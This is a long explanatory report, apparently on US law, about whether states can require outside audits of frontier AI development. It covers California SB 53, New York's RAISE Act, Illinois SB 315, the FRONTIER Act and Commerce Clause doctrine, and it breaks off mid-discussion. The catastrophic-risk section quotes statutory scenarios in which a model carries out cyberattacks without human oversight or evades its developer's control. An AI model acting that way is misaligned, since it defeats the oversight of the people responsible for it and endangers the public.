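# State and federal power over frontier AI: can US states require outside checks on how models are developed?

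## The question and four kinds of third-party requirement

US states have begun to regulate the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California acted in September 2025 and New York followed. Illinois became the third state in July 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls strong opposition from the Trump administration. All three states require large developers to publish how they manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and Illinois also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year. Congress has passed no statute on the subject, which raises questions about power as well as safety. May a single state require a company to open the development of its models to outside checks? At what point does such a requirement become vulnerable to legal challenge? What could Congress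 or the President do to displace it?

The answer depends a good deal on what "outside check" means. The phrase covers both a duty to disclose whether anyone outside the company tested a model and a rule that bars the company from starting training until someone else agrees.

### State power and federal power

American states have a general power, called the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people, so they do not need a specific grant of authority to legislate. Congress, by contrast, must base each statute on a power listed in the Constitution. Those powers are broad in practice because they include regulating commerce among the states, and a company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in others is plainly engaged in that commerce.

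When a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution gives the federal law priority, which lawyers call preemption. Without a valid federal law to preempt it, a state statute stands unless it violates the Constitution itself. For example, a state may not violate the guarantee of free speech or unduly burden interstate trade, a limit that courts infer from Congress's commerce power. A developer that wants to escape a state requirement can therefore argue in court that the requirement is unconstitutional, or seek a federal law that preempts it.

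### Frontier models, frontier developers and catastrophic risk

The state statutes share a vocabulary, which is easiest to read in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run.

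A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which in California are those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

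Senate Bill No. 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the everyday phrase suggests, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal activity and information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. Most common complaints about AI, such as biased hiring tools and misleading chatbots, also fall outside it.

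The definition covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Under this definition, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before any customer uses it, for instance if thieves copy it from a server or if it escapes control during internal use. A state worried about such cases has a reason to examine what happens inside the company well before a product reaches its residents.

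### Development rules and deployment rules

Development rules govern how a company trains, tests and releases a model, while deployment rules govern how others use it in products and services, such as when an employer screens applicants with it or a business offers a chatbot to children. Federal legislators have tried to use this distinction to divide regulatory authority between states and the federal government. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 discussion draft that would have barred states, for three years, from specifically regulating the development of an AI model, while leaving them free to regulate what happens afterwards.

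The statutory word "deploy" can mislead here, because Senate Bill No. 53 uses it for the developer's own act of making a model available to a third party. A California duty that arises when a developer "deploys" a model is therefore a duty about release, and belongs with the development rules. That placement is open to dispute, because the June draft put the "distribution" and "offering" of AI systems among the activities that states could still regulate.

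Many laws straddle the line between development and deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public. It looks like a deployment rule, but that label becomes doubtful if compliance means changing how someone trains, tests or designs the underlying model. A workable test, though no court has adopted it for this purpose, is what the company must change to comply. If it must change the model or the safeguards around the model's training, the rule regulates development, whatever event triggers it.

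### Four kinds of requirement

Outside checks on development differ in who makes the judgment, what standard they apply, when they apply it, and what happens if the judgment is unfavorable. The standard is often the developer's frontier AI framework, which is its written plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks.

| Requirement | Who decides | Against what standard | When | After a bad result |
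|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The developer | None for safety; statements must be true | At release, and when the framework changes | Readers draw their own conclusions |
| Compliance audit | An outside auditor | The developer's own framework, and sometimes the statute's other duties | Usually once a year | A report of deviations, which officials can act on |
| Adequacy assessment | An outside assessor | Whether the safeguards are good enough | At intervals or continuously | Recommendations, and a warning to the regulator |
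| Approval requirement | Someone other than the developer | Whatever the law sets | Before training or release | The developer may not go ahead |

California's law is the model for a **disclosure duty**. Under Senate Bill No. 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its report on each new model must summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outsiders can apparently comply by saying so. But a developer must also follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about having done so, which means that voluntary outside testing becomes a legal obligation once a company writes it into its framework. The company can remove the promise, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1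 million, as Future of Privacy Forum notes.

**Compliance audit.** Illinois took this further step, which the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Starting in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, the company must retain an independent third party each year to audit it. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor examines the company's compliance with the statute and its internal controls. The statute requires the company to follow its published framework, so the audit covers that too. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency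 management agency and attorney general.

Levi and colleagues list penalties of up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply to failures such as not commissioning the audit, not publishing a required document or not reporting a safety incident. An unfavorable audit report is not listed as a violation, but it gives the attorney general, who alone can enforce the statute, an account of where the company fell short.

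A compliance audit doesn't assess whether the developer's framework is adequate. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before each release it will run one test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and it runs that test. The auditor should find full compliance, even if any competent biologist would have wanted twenty tests.

**Adequacy assessment.** An adequacy assessment closes that gap by having an outsider judge the plan itself. The most fully drafted version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill includes both kinds of check. Large developers would need an annual audit of their compliance with their own frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also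 have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers.

The IVO would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Read literally, this resembles an expected-value test. In a hypothetical case, an assessor expects $50 billion of benefits from a model and sees a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the mitigation is acceptable. If the chance were 6 percent, the expected loss would be $60 billion and the mitigation would not be acceptable. The word "outweigh" does leave an assessor room to count mass death more heavily than this arithmetic does. Oddly, identical safeguards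 could pass for a very useful model and fail for a less useful one.

Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection applies most strongly to adequacy assessments. A compliance auditor can compare a developer's conduct with a document, but an adequacy assessor has to judge how much danger is tolerable, and two qualified assessors could differ widely.

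Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. A developer could be penalized for failures such as refusing access, not responding or not publishing, but not for disagreeing with the assessor. The bill does direct the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but the phrase appears among provisions on licensing assessors, and it is unclear whether it could apply to a developer.

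**Approval requirement.** The developer may not train or release a model until someone else has agreed, much as a drug company may not market a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration approves it. An overworked approver can therefore hold up a model without finding anything wrong with it. Under a disclosure duty, an audit or an assessment, the developer may go ahead unless and until someone stops it. California, New York and Illinois have all stopped short of requiring approval.

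### Hard cases at the borders

Real proposals mix these features, and a drafter can make one kind of requirement look like another. Suppose a statute bars a developer from releasing a model without a current audit. If any audit will do, even a damning one, the developer still decides whether to release the model, because it can publish a bad report and go ahead. The statute then requires a compliance audit, with an unusually severe sanction for skipping it. If the audit must come back clean, the auditor holds a veto and the statute imposes an approval requirement, even if it never uses the word "approval". A statute that accepts any audit also becomes an approval requirement in effect if only two or three firms are qualified to do the audit and all of them decline the work.

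The FRONTIER Act contains a registration requirement that resembles a license but is much weaker. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without paying a fee and keeping a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official evaluates any safeguard before the company proceeds. The penalty for ignoring the requirement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which a company that spends billions on training could treat as a cost of doing business. The bill's penalty for refusing an assessor access runs to $1 million a day. The registration requirement can therefore weigh less on a developer than the access requirement, even though failing to register bars the company from developing a model and refusing access does not.

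A voluntary certificate that lowers liability can also be difficult to classify. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and the bill-tracking site LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarizes it as creating a legal presumption that might protect developers of certified models in civil suits. (Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of the bill in September 2026. CIO Dive describes the enacted law as setting out how verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.) A developer could decline such a certificate and still release its model, so the certificate is an optional adequacy assessment rather than an approval requirement. How free that choice is depends on the liability developers face without a certificate. If a state made developers pay for all harm regardless of fault but exempted certificate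 holders, few companies would risk going without one, and the certifier would have something close to a veto over releases.

The kind of requirement is the same whether a private body or a state agency fills the role. For example, a rule that forbids release until an outside body agrees is an approval requirement, whether that body is an agency or a licensed company. The choice does affect which legal objections are available, because giving public power to a private company raises problems that giving it to an agency does not.

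A government power to stop a model differs from a power to approve it because the developer is free to act until an order arrives. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend training, release or internal use upon finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at any hearing. If an IVO, one of the bill's private assessors, saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide whether to halt the model.

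The timing of a check also matters. Before release, assessors can test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Before training, they have only plans, security arrangements and the record of earlier models, so they have to rely on prediction. But a check before training is early enough to prevent theft or internal misuse of the new model, while a check before release comes too late for that.

A requirement for a check before training is also hard to draft. Under Senate Bill No. 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained a frontier model or started to, so a new company that has ordered many chips and plans to train one is not yet covered. A legislature that wanted to require consent before training would have to base the duty on the computing power a company intends to use. It would also have to define when training starts, because developers keep modifying their models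 and the statute adds the computing power used for those changes to the total.

### A developer in three states

Suppose a company has its headquarters and researchers in California, trains a frontier model in a data center in Texas, and sells access over the internet to residents of a third state, where it has no office, servers or staff. The third state's legislature adopts each of the four requirements in turn, for any large developer that sells to its residents.

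The disclosure duty requires the company to post a document. It can use the same text for every state, and nothing in California or Texas has to change. The compliance audit reaches further, because the auditor will want to read records and question staff in California and may need to inspect security in Texas. The auditor still measures all this against the company's own plan.

In an adequacy assessment, an assessor acting under the third state's law judges whether that plan is good enough. The assessor might recommend more safety training for the model, or tighter protection of the Texas servers. The company can decline, but it must explain why to officials of a state where it does none of this work. If it agrees to the extra training and maintains one version of the model for the whole country, customers everywhere get the altered model.

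Approval before release would let the third state keep the model from its own residents. The company could still sell elsewhere in the meantime, provided it can tell where its customers are. Approval before training is much more intrusive. The state cannot send anyone to Texas to halt a training run, so in practice it would enforce the rule by blocking sales within the state of any model trained without its consent. The company would have to decide before training whether to ask for consent or give up that market. If it asks, the state refuses and the company obeys, the model is never trained and nobody in any state gets it.

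If California adopted the same four laws, it would be regulating a company based in the state, so objections about regulating conduct in other states would be somewhat weaker. Objections about compelled speech or the power of private approvers would be largely unchanged.

### Where things stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute had settled whether states can require outside checks. Over the previous year, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the incoming Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that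 Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The July text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party auditing, but the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Trahan published a summary of the change on November 19 but had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the panel Keith covered on December 1, neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Illinois's audit requirement would not take effect for another 13 months.

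## What state laws require of frontier developers

Illinois was the first state to enact an audit requirement for frontier developers, but California's legislature had voted for one two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began and keep the ability to shut the model down. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the bill.

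The audit in SB 1047 was a compliance audit, but it covered more than the one Illinois later adopted because the bill itself set some safety duties. For example, a developer could not make a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties.

Under the limit on release, the developer could decide for itself, without outside approval, whether to release a model, but it might later have to defend that decision in court against the attorney general. A nervous company might still have wanted a clean audit before each release, though the bill did not require one. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* identifies liability as an important difference between SB 1047 and its successor. The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made large developers liable for harms their models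 caused. Wiener wrote "No liability" at the end of a message announcing changes to the new bill.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to measuring a model's danger by its size and cost. He argued that a small, specialized model could be just as harmful, while the bill would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large one. He accepted that California might need to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing, but he wanted any such law to rest on evidence. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes Wiener's next bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

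### How California's SB 53 lost its audits

In July 2025, SB 53 would still have required large developers to undergo annual third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained at the time that this carried out the working group's recommendation to use third-party assessments. The audits would start only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The committee had already chosen a modest form of third-party assessment, which can cover much more than whether a company keeps its own promises.

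By September, legislators had removed the audits from the bill, even though it had delayed them by more than four years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal first among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it.

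The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it applies, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model), and its use of third parties. The law therefore handles outside checks through a duty to disclose.

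Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Officials can learn about a model from these confidential summaries long before its release, which they cannot do from a transparency report. But the developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself, and no outsider has to examine the model.

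The attorney general has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026. The law overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Office may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions as another way for developers to comply.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still negotiating. As passed, the bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit much like the one in SB 1047. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

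Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. As is common in New York, she signed the text the legislature had passed, which still contained the limit on release, and a second bill made the agreed changes. That bill, S.8828, removed the limit and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the amended act, SB 53 and the Illinois law as sharing one core template. The legislatures of California and New York have both passed bans on unreasonably risky releases, but neither state has such a ban now.

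An early draft of the New York bill also required annual third-party audits. The current law does not, though it still requires a large developer to report how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model. The lack of an audit requirement is why Levi and colleagues could describe Illinois as going a significant step further than both of its predecessors.

New York is stricter than California in some other respects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, later violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million, and large developers must keep information about their ownership and business on file with the state. The state can also write rules under the act, so some details may change without a new statute. The attorney general enforces the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

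### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois started from the same template but restored the audit requirement, which California had dropped under industry pressure the year before. MeriTalk reports that the bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, takes effect in stages. From January 1, 2027, developers must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028, which is also the earliest date a company can be required to have an audit. The first auditors may therefore have little history of compliance with Illinois law to examine, although developers will have had California frameworks for two years by then. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires its first auditor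 late in 2028 might publish nothing from the audit until 2029.

#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with only Section 10 of the act, which requires companies to keep a framework and review it yearly, publish transparency reports, send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents to the state on time and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. But the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, so an auditor could find that a company ignored its own incident procedure.

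Most of what an auditor can test will come from the framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that no more than 20 named employees can reach the weights of an unreleased model. The auditor can ask for the access list, and if it has 60 names, the report should describe a material deviation. If the company promises only "appropriate access controls", the auditor has much less to test. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and the act does little to prevent that beyond listing the topics every framework must address.

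One part of the audit goes beyond comparing the company's conduct with its promises. The auditor must give a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its duties. Deciding whether a head of safety has real authority requires a judgment about management, and a company could fail on this point even if all its documents were in order. The framework must also describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before it deploys a model. The auditor can check whether that review took place but has no duty to say whether its conclusion was right.

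#### Who may do the audit

Illinois does not license or register auditors. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired such experts for earlier work could qualify, and so could a small technical group that knew how to run an audit. The developer chooses the auditor, and no agency has to confirm the choice.

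The act's independence rules bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. The act does not define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract would. The act also does not explicitly bar auditors from auditing their own earlier work, the developer's staff from moving to the audit team, or developers from keeping the same auditor for many years. An auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the results.

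#### Access to company material

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. The developer may protect secrets by restricting note-taking and copying, requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, and imposing confidentiality terms.

The word "materials" leaves some doubt about how far an auditor's access goes. It plainly covers test results, access logs and internal policies. The act does not mention interviews with staff or hands-on testing of the model, and a developer could argue that neither counts as material. An auditor could reply that nobody can assess whether senior personnel have been "empowered" without talking to them. The internal-controls requirement therefore supports the auditor's case for interviews much more than the case for testing the model.

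#### The report and its readers

The auditor recommends better ways to ensure compliance, which is narrower than recommending better safeguards. Besides its findings, the report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, list the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. These details let readers judge how thorough the audit was.

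The company must publish the redacted report and a high-level summary of the findings. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, where it can do so without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

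The emergency management agency and the attorney general can request access to the audit report, but their access is also subject to redactions. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in officials' possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to hold one at times. The attorney general might obtain one through a lawsuit, but ordinarily the auditor and the company may be the only ones who have read the full report.

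#### Penalties and the duty to file

Under the act's penalty section, a developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework as well as for failing to have the audit done, so some audit findings may be violations. The 60-name access list in the example above could expose the company to a penalty, with the amount depending on the severity of the violation. The act does not give private citizens a right to sue.

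A separate provision reads much more like a license. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement contains much the same company details as the one in the FRONTIER Act, and the developer must renew it every year. The agency may prescribe the form and ask for further information, but the act gives it no power to refuse a complete filing because a model seems dangerous. The fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, a tenth of the daily fine in the federal bill, plus any fees owed.

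#### Federal standards and city rules

Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the agency has designated federal laws, regulations or guidance that satisfy all of the act's conditions. The federal standard must require incident reporting equivalent to or stricter than Illinois's and aim to control catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. It must also require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, so a standard that required only disclosure would not qualify.

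A developer that chooses the federal route must declare its choice to the agency. It then counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates Illinois law. Illinois would accept the federal standard in place of its own rules but keep its power to penalize the company. The state offers this option voluntarily, and it works only while the Illinois act remains enforceable.

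Illinois law also gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so Chicago could not add its own audit rule. The wording is broader than California's, which covers only local rules on managing catastrophic risk.

### California's two laws about auditors

California returned to outside checks in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. They set rules for auditors of AI systems in general, not only frontier models, but neither requires a developer to have an audit.

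SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates IVOs. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designating IVOs, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency will consider the applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the IVO market rates but may not tie payment to the outcome. A designated IVO reports to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and funding.

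The law states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or deploy an AI system in California. An audit does give a developer a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. For example, if a criminal used a model to empty thousands of bank accounts and the victims sued the developer for negligence, the developer could point to its audit as evidence of care, but the jury could still find that it was careless. A developer that ignored the standards would not be liable for that reason alone.

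Earlier versions of the bill offered more, such as the legal presumption that LegiPlex describes. By January 2026, the bill would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, an idea that came from an organization called Fathom, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later draft defined a covered audit as either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition keeps only an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO must still have expertise in assessing risk, so it could offer a broader assessment to a willing client. The designation criteria concern AI systems and models "in operation", which also suggests that the law is not aimed at oversight of training.

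AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors rather than developers. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is much less selective than designation as an IVO. The auditor pays a fee and submits a description of its services, certifications and standard procedures, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the violation, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

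AB 1405's independence rules fill several gaps in Illinois's rules. An auditor may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no such waiting period. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

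The audit report must also describe its limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. Illinois requires a description of the methods used and the information reviewed, but it does not as directly require the auditor to disclose what it did not see.

An auditor working for a developer under Illinois's law may not need to register in California. AB 1405 covers audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law" and has applicants list the California laws under which they conduct audits, so "state law" most likely means California's. But a large developer will probably use one framework in both states, and SB 53 requires it to follow that framework. An auditor that tests the framework for Illinois and offers the result as evidence of compliance in California would be wise to register. The question does not arise before 2029, so the first Illinois audits can take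 place before any of these laws has a state registry of auditors in operation.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Her view fits the history of SB 53, when legislators had worried that there were too few auditors to meet a mandate. That objection would be harder to make in a state that has registered auditors and published criteria for choosing them. However, neither law commits California to require audits later.

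### Bills in other states

Like SB 315, two other Illinois bills, both from Representative Daniel Didech, proposed audits. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, introduced in February 2025, would have required developers to publish a risk assessment every 90 days and hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year to report on whether they had followed their own protocol. The later *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined audits of large frontier developers with child-safety plans for large chatbot providers.

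The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a competing proposal by Senator Bill Cunningham, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication requirements by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by entering a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Other bills before the Illinois legislature within about a year would instead have had an auditor check what developers published.

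In Michigan, House Bill 4668 (2025) proposed an annual third-party audit of a large developer's compliance with its own safety protocol, much like Didech's first bill. Utah's House Bill 286 (2026), sponsored by Doug Fiefia, centered on published plans for public safety and child protection. Virginia considered a licensing system for IVOs but chose to study the idea instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 384, enacted in 2026, directs a legislative commission to examine how such a system might develop.

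### The enacted laws compared

The first three laws below place their heavier duties on large frontier developers, which all three define in much the same way. The last two apply to auditors.

| Law | Outside check | Kind | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer describes its use of third parties | Disclosure duty | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
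| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developer reports third-party involvement | Disclosure duty | Attorney general; up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit every year | Compliance audit | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Audit by a state-designated IVO, if the developer wants one | Voluntary compliance audit | Agency may suspend or end an IVO's designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
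| California AB 1405 | No audit duty; auditors must register | Regulation of auditors | Agency may remove an auditor and refer the case | January 2029 |

None of these laws requires approval or an adequacy assessment. Once a large developer has made the filings that Illinois and New York require, these laws let it train and release a frontier model without anyone's consent. A damning audit in Illinois could lead to a penalty but would not by itself keep the model off the market.

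## Can a state regulate development that happens elsewhere?

Illinois's audit requirement will apply mostly to companies that are based in other states and train their models in data centers around the country. A company audited in San Francisco under an Illinois statute can fairly ask whether Illinois has the authority to require the audit. The relevant constitutional doctrine is the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. It applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

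Some justices have argued that the limit belongs under a different clause, but courts continue to apply it. Lawyers usually divide it into three tests, under which a state law risks being struck down if it discriminates against outsiders, controls conduct wholly outside the state, or burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state's residents.

### Discrimination, outside control and excessive burden

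The leading modern decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), places discrimination at the "very core" of the doctrine. The decision discusses a 1935 case in which New York had barred out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk in the state unless they received at least the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own farmers. The rule prevented farmers with better pasture and lower costs from using that advantage to charge less, and the Court treated it as equivalent to a tariff.

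Frontier AI laws are hard to challenge as discrimination against out-of-state companies because they apply the same computing power and revenue thresholds wherever a company is based. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) concede that few recent AI proposals explicitly discriminate against outsiders. Their publisher, Andreessen Horowitz, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and opposes many state AI laws.

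A state such as Illinois may be able to regulate an industry made up almost entirely of out-of-state companies. The Court considered a similar situation in 1978, in Exxon's challenge to a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running gas stations. Maryland had no oil producers, so the law burdened only out-of-state companies. The Court upheld it because other out-of-state companies could take over the business.

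A legislature could still discriminate by accident. If it required auditors to have an office in the state, or developers to have their models tested at a laboratory there, it would steer work toward local firms.

The test for whether a state is controlling conduct outside its borders comes from cases such as *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required out-of-state beer sellers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. A brewer therefore had to consider Connecticut law before offering a discount in a neighboring state. The Court struck down the requirement and criticized state laws whose "practical effect" is to control commerce wholly outside the state. A broad reading of that phrase would threaten any state law that leads a national company to change how it operates.

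The burden test takes its name from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona. The grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Courts also consider whether the state could have served its purpose equally well with less effect on other states.

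### The pork case

In November 2018, California voters approved Proposition 12 with about 63 percent of the vote. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs confined so tightly that they cannot lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. The ban applies wherever the pigs were raised. California has about 13 percent of the country's pork consumers but imports almost all its pork, so the law in effect set conditions for farms in states like Iowa and North Carolina.

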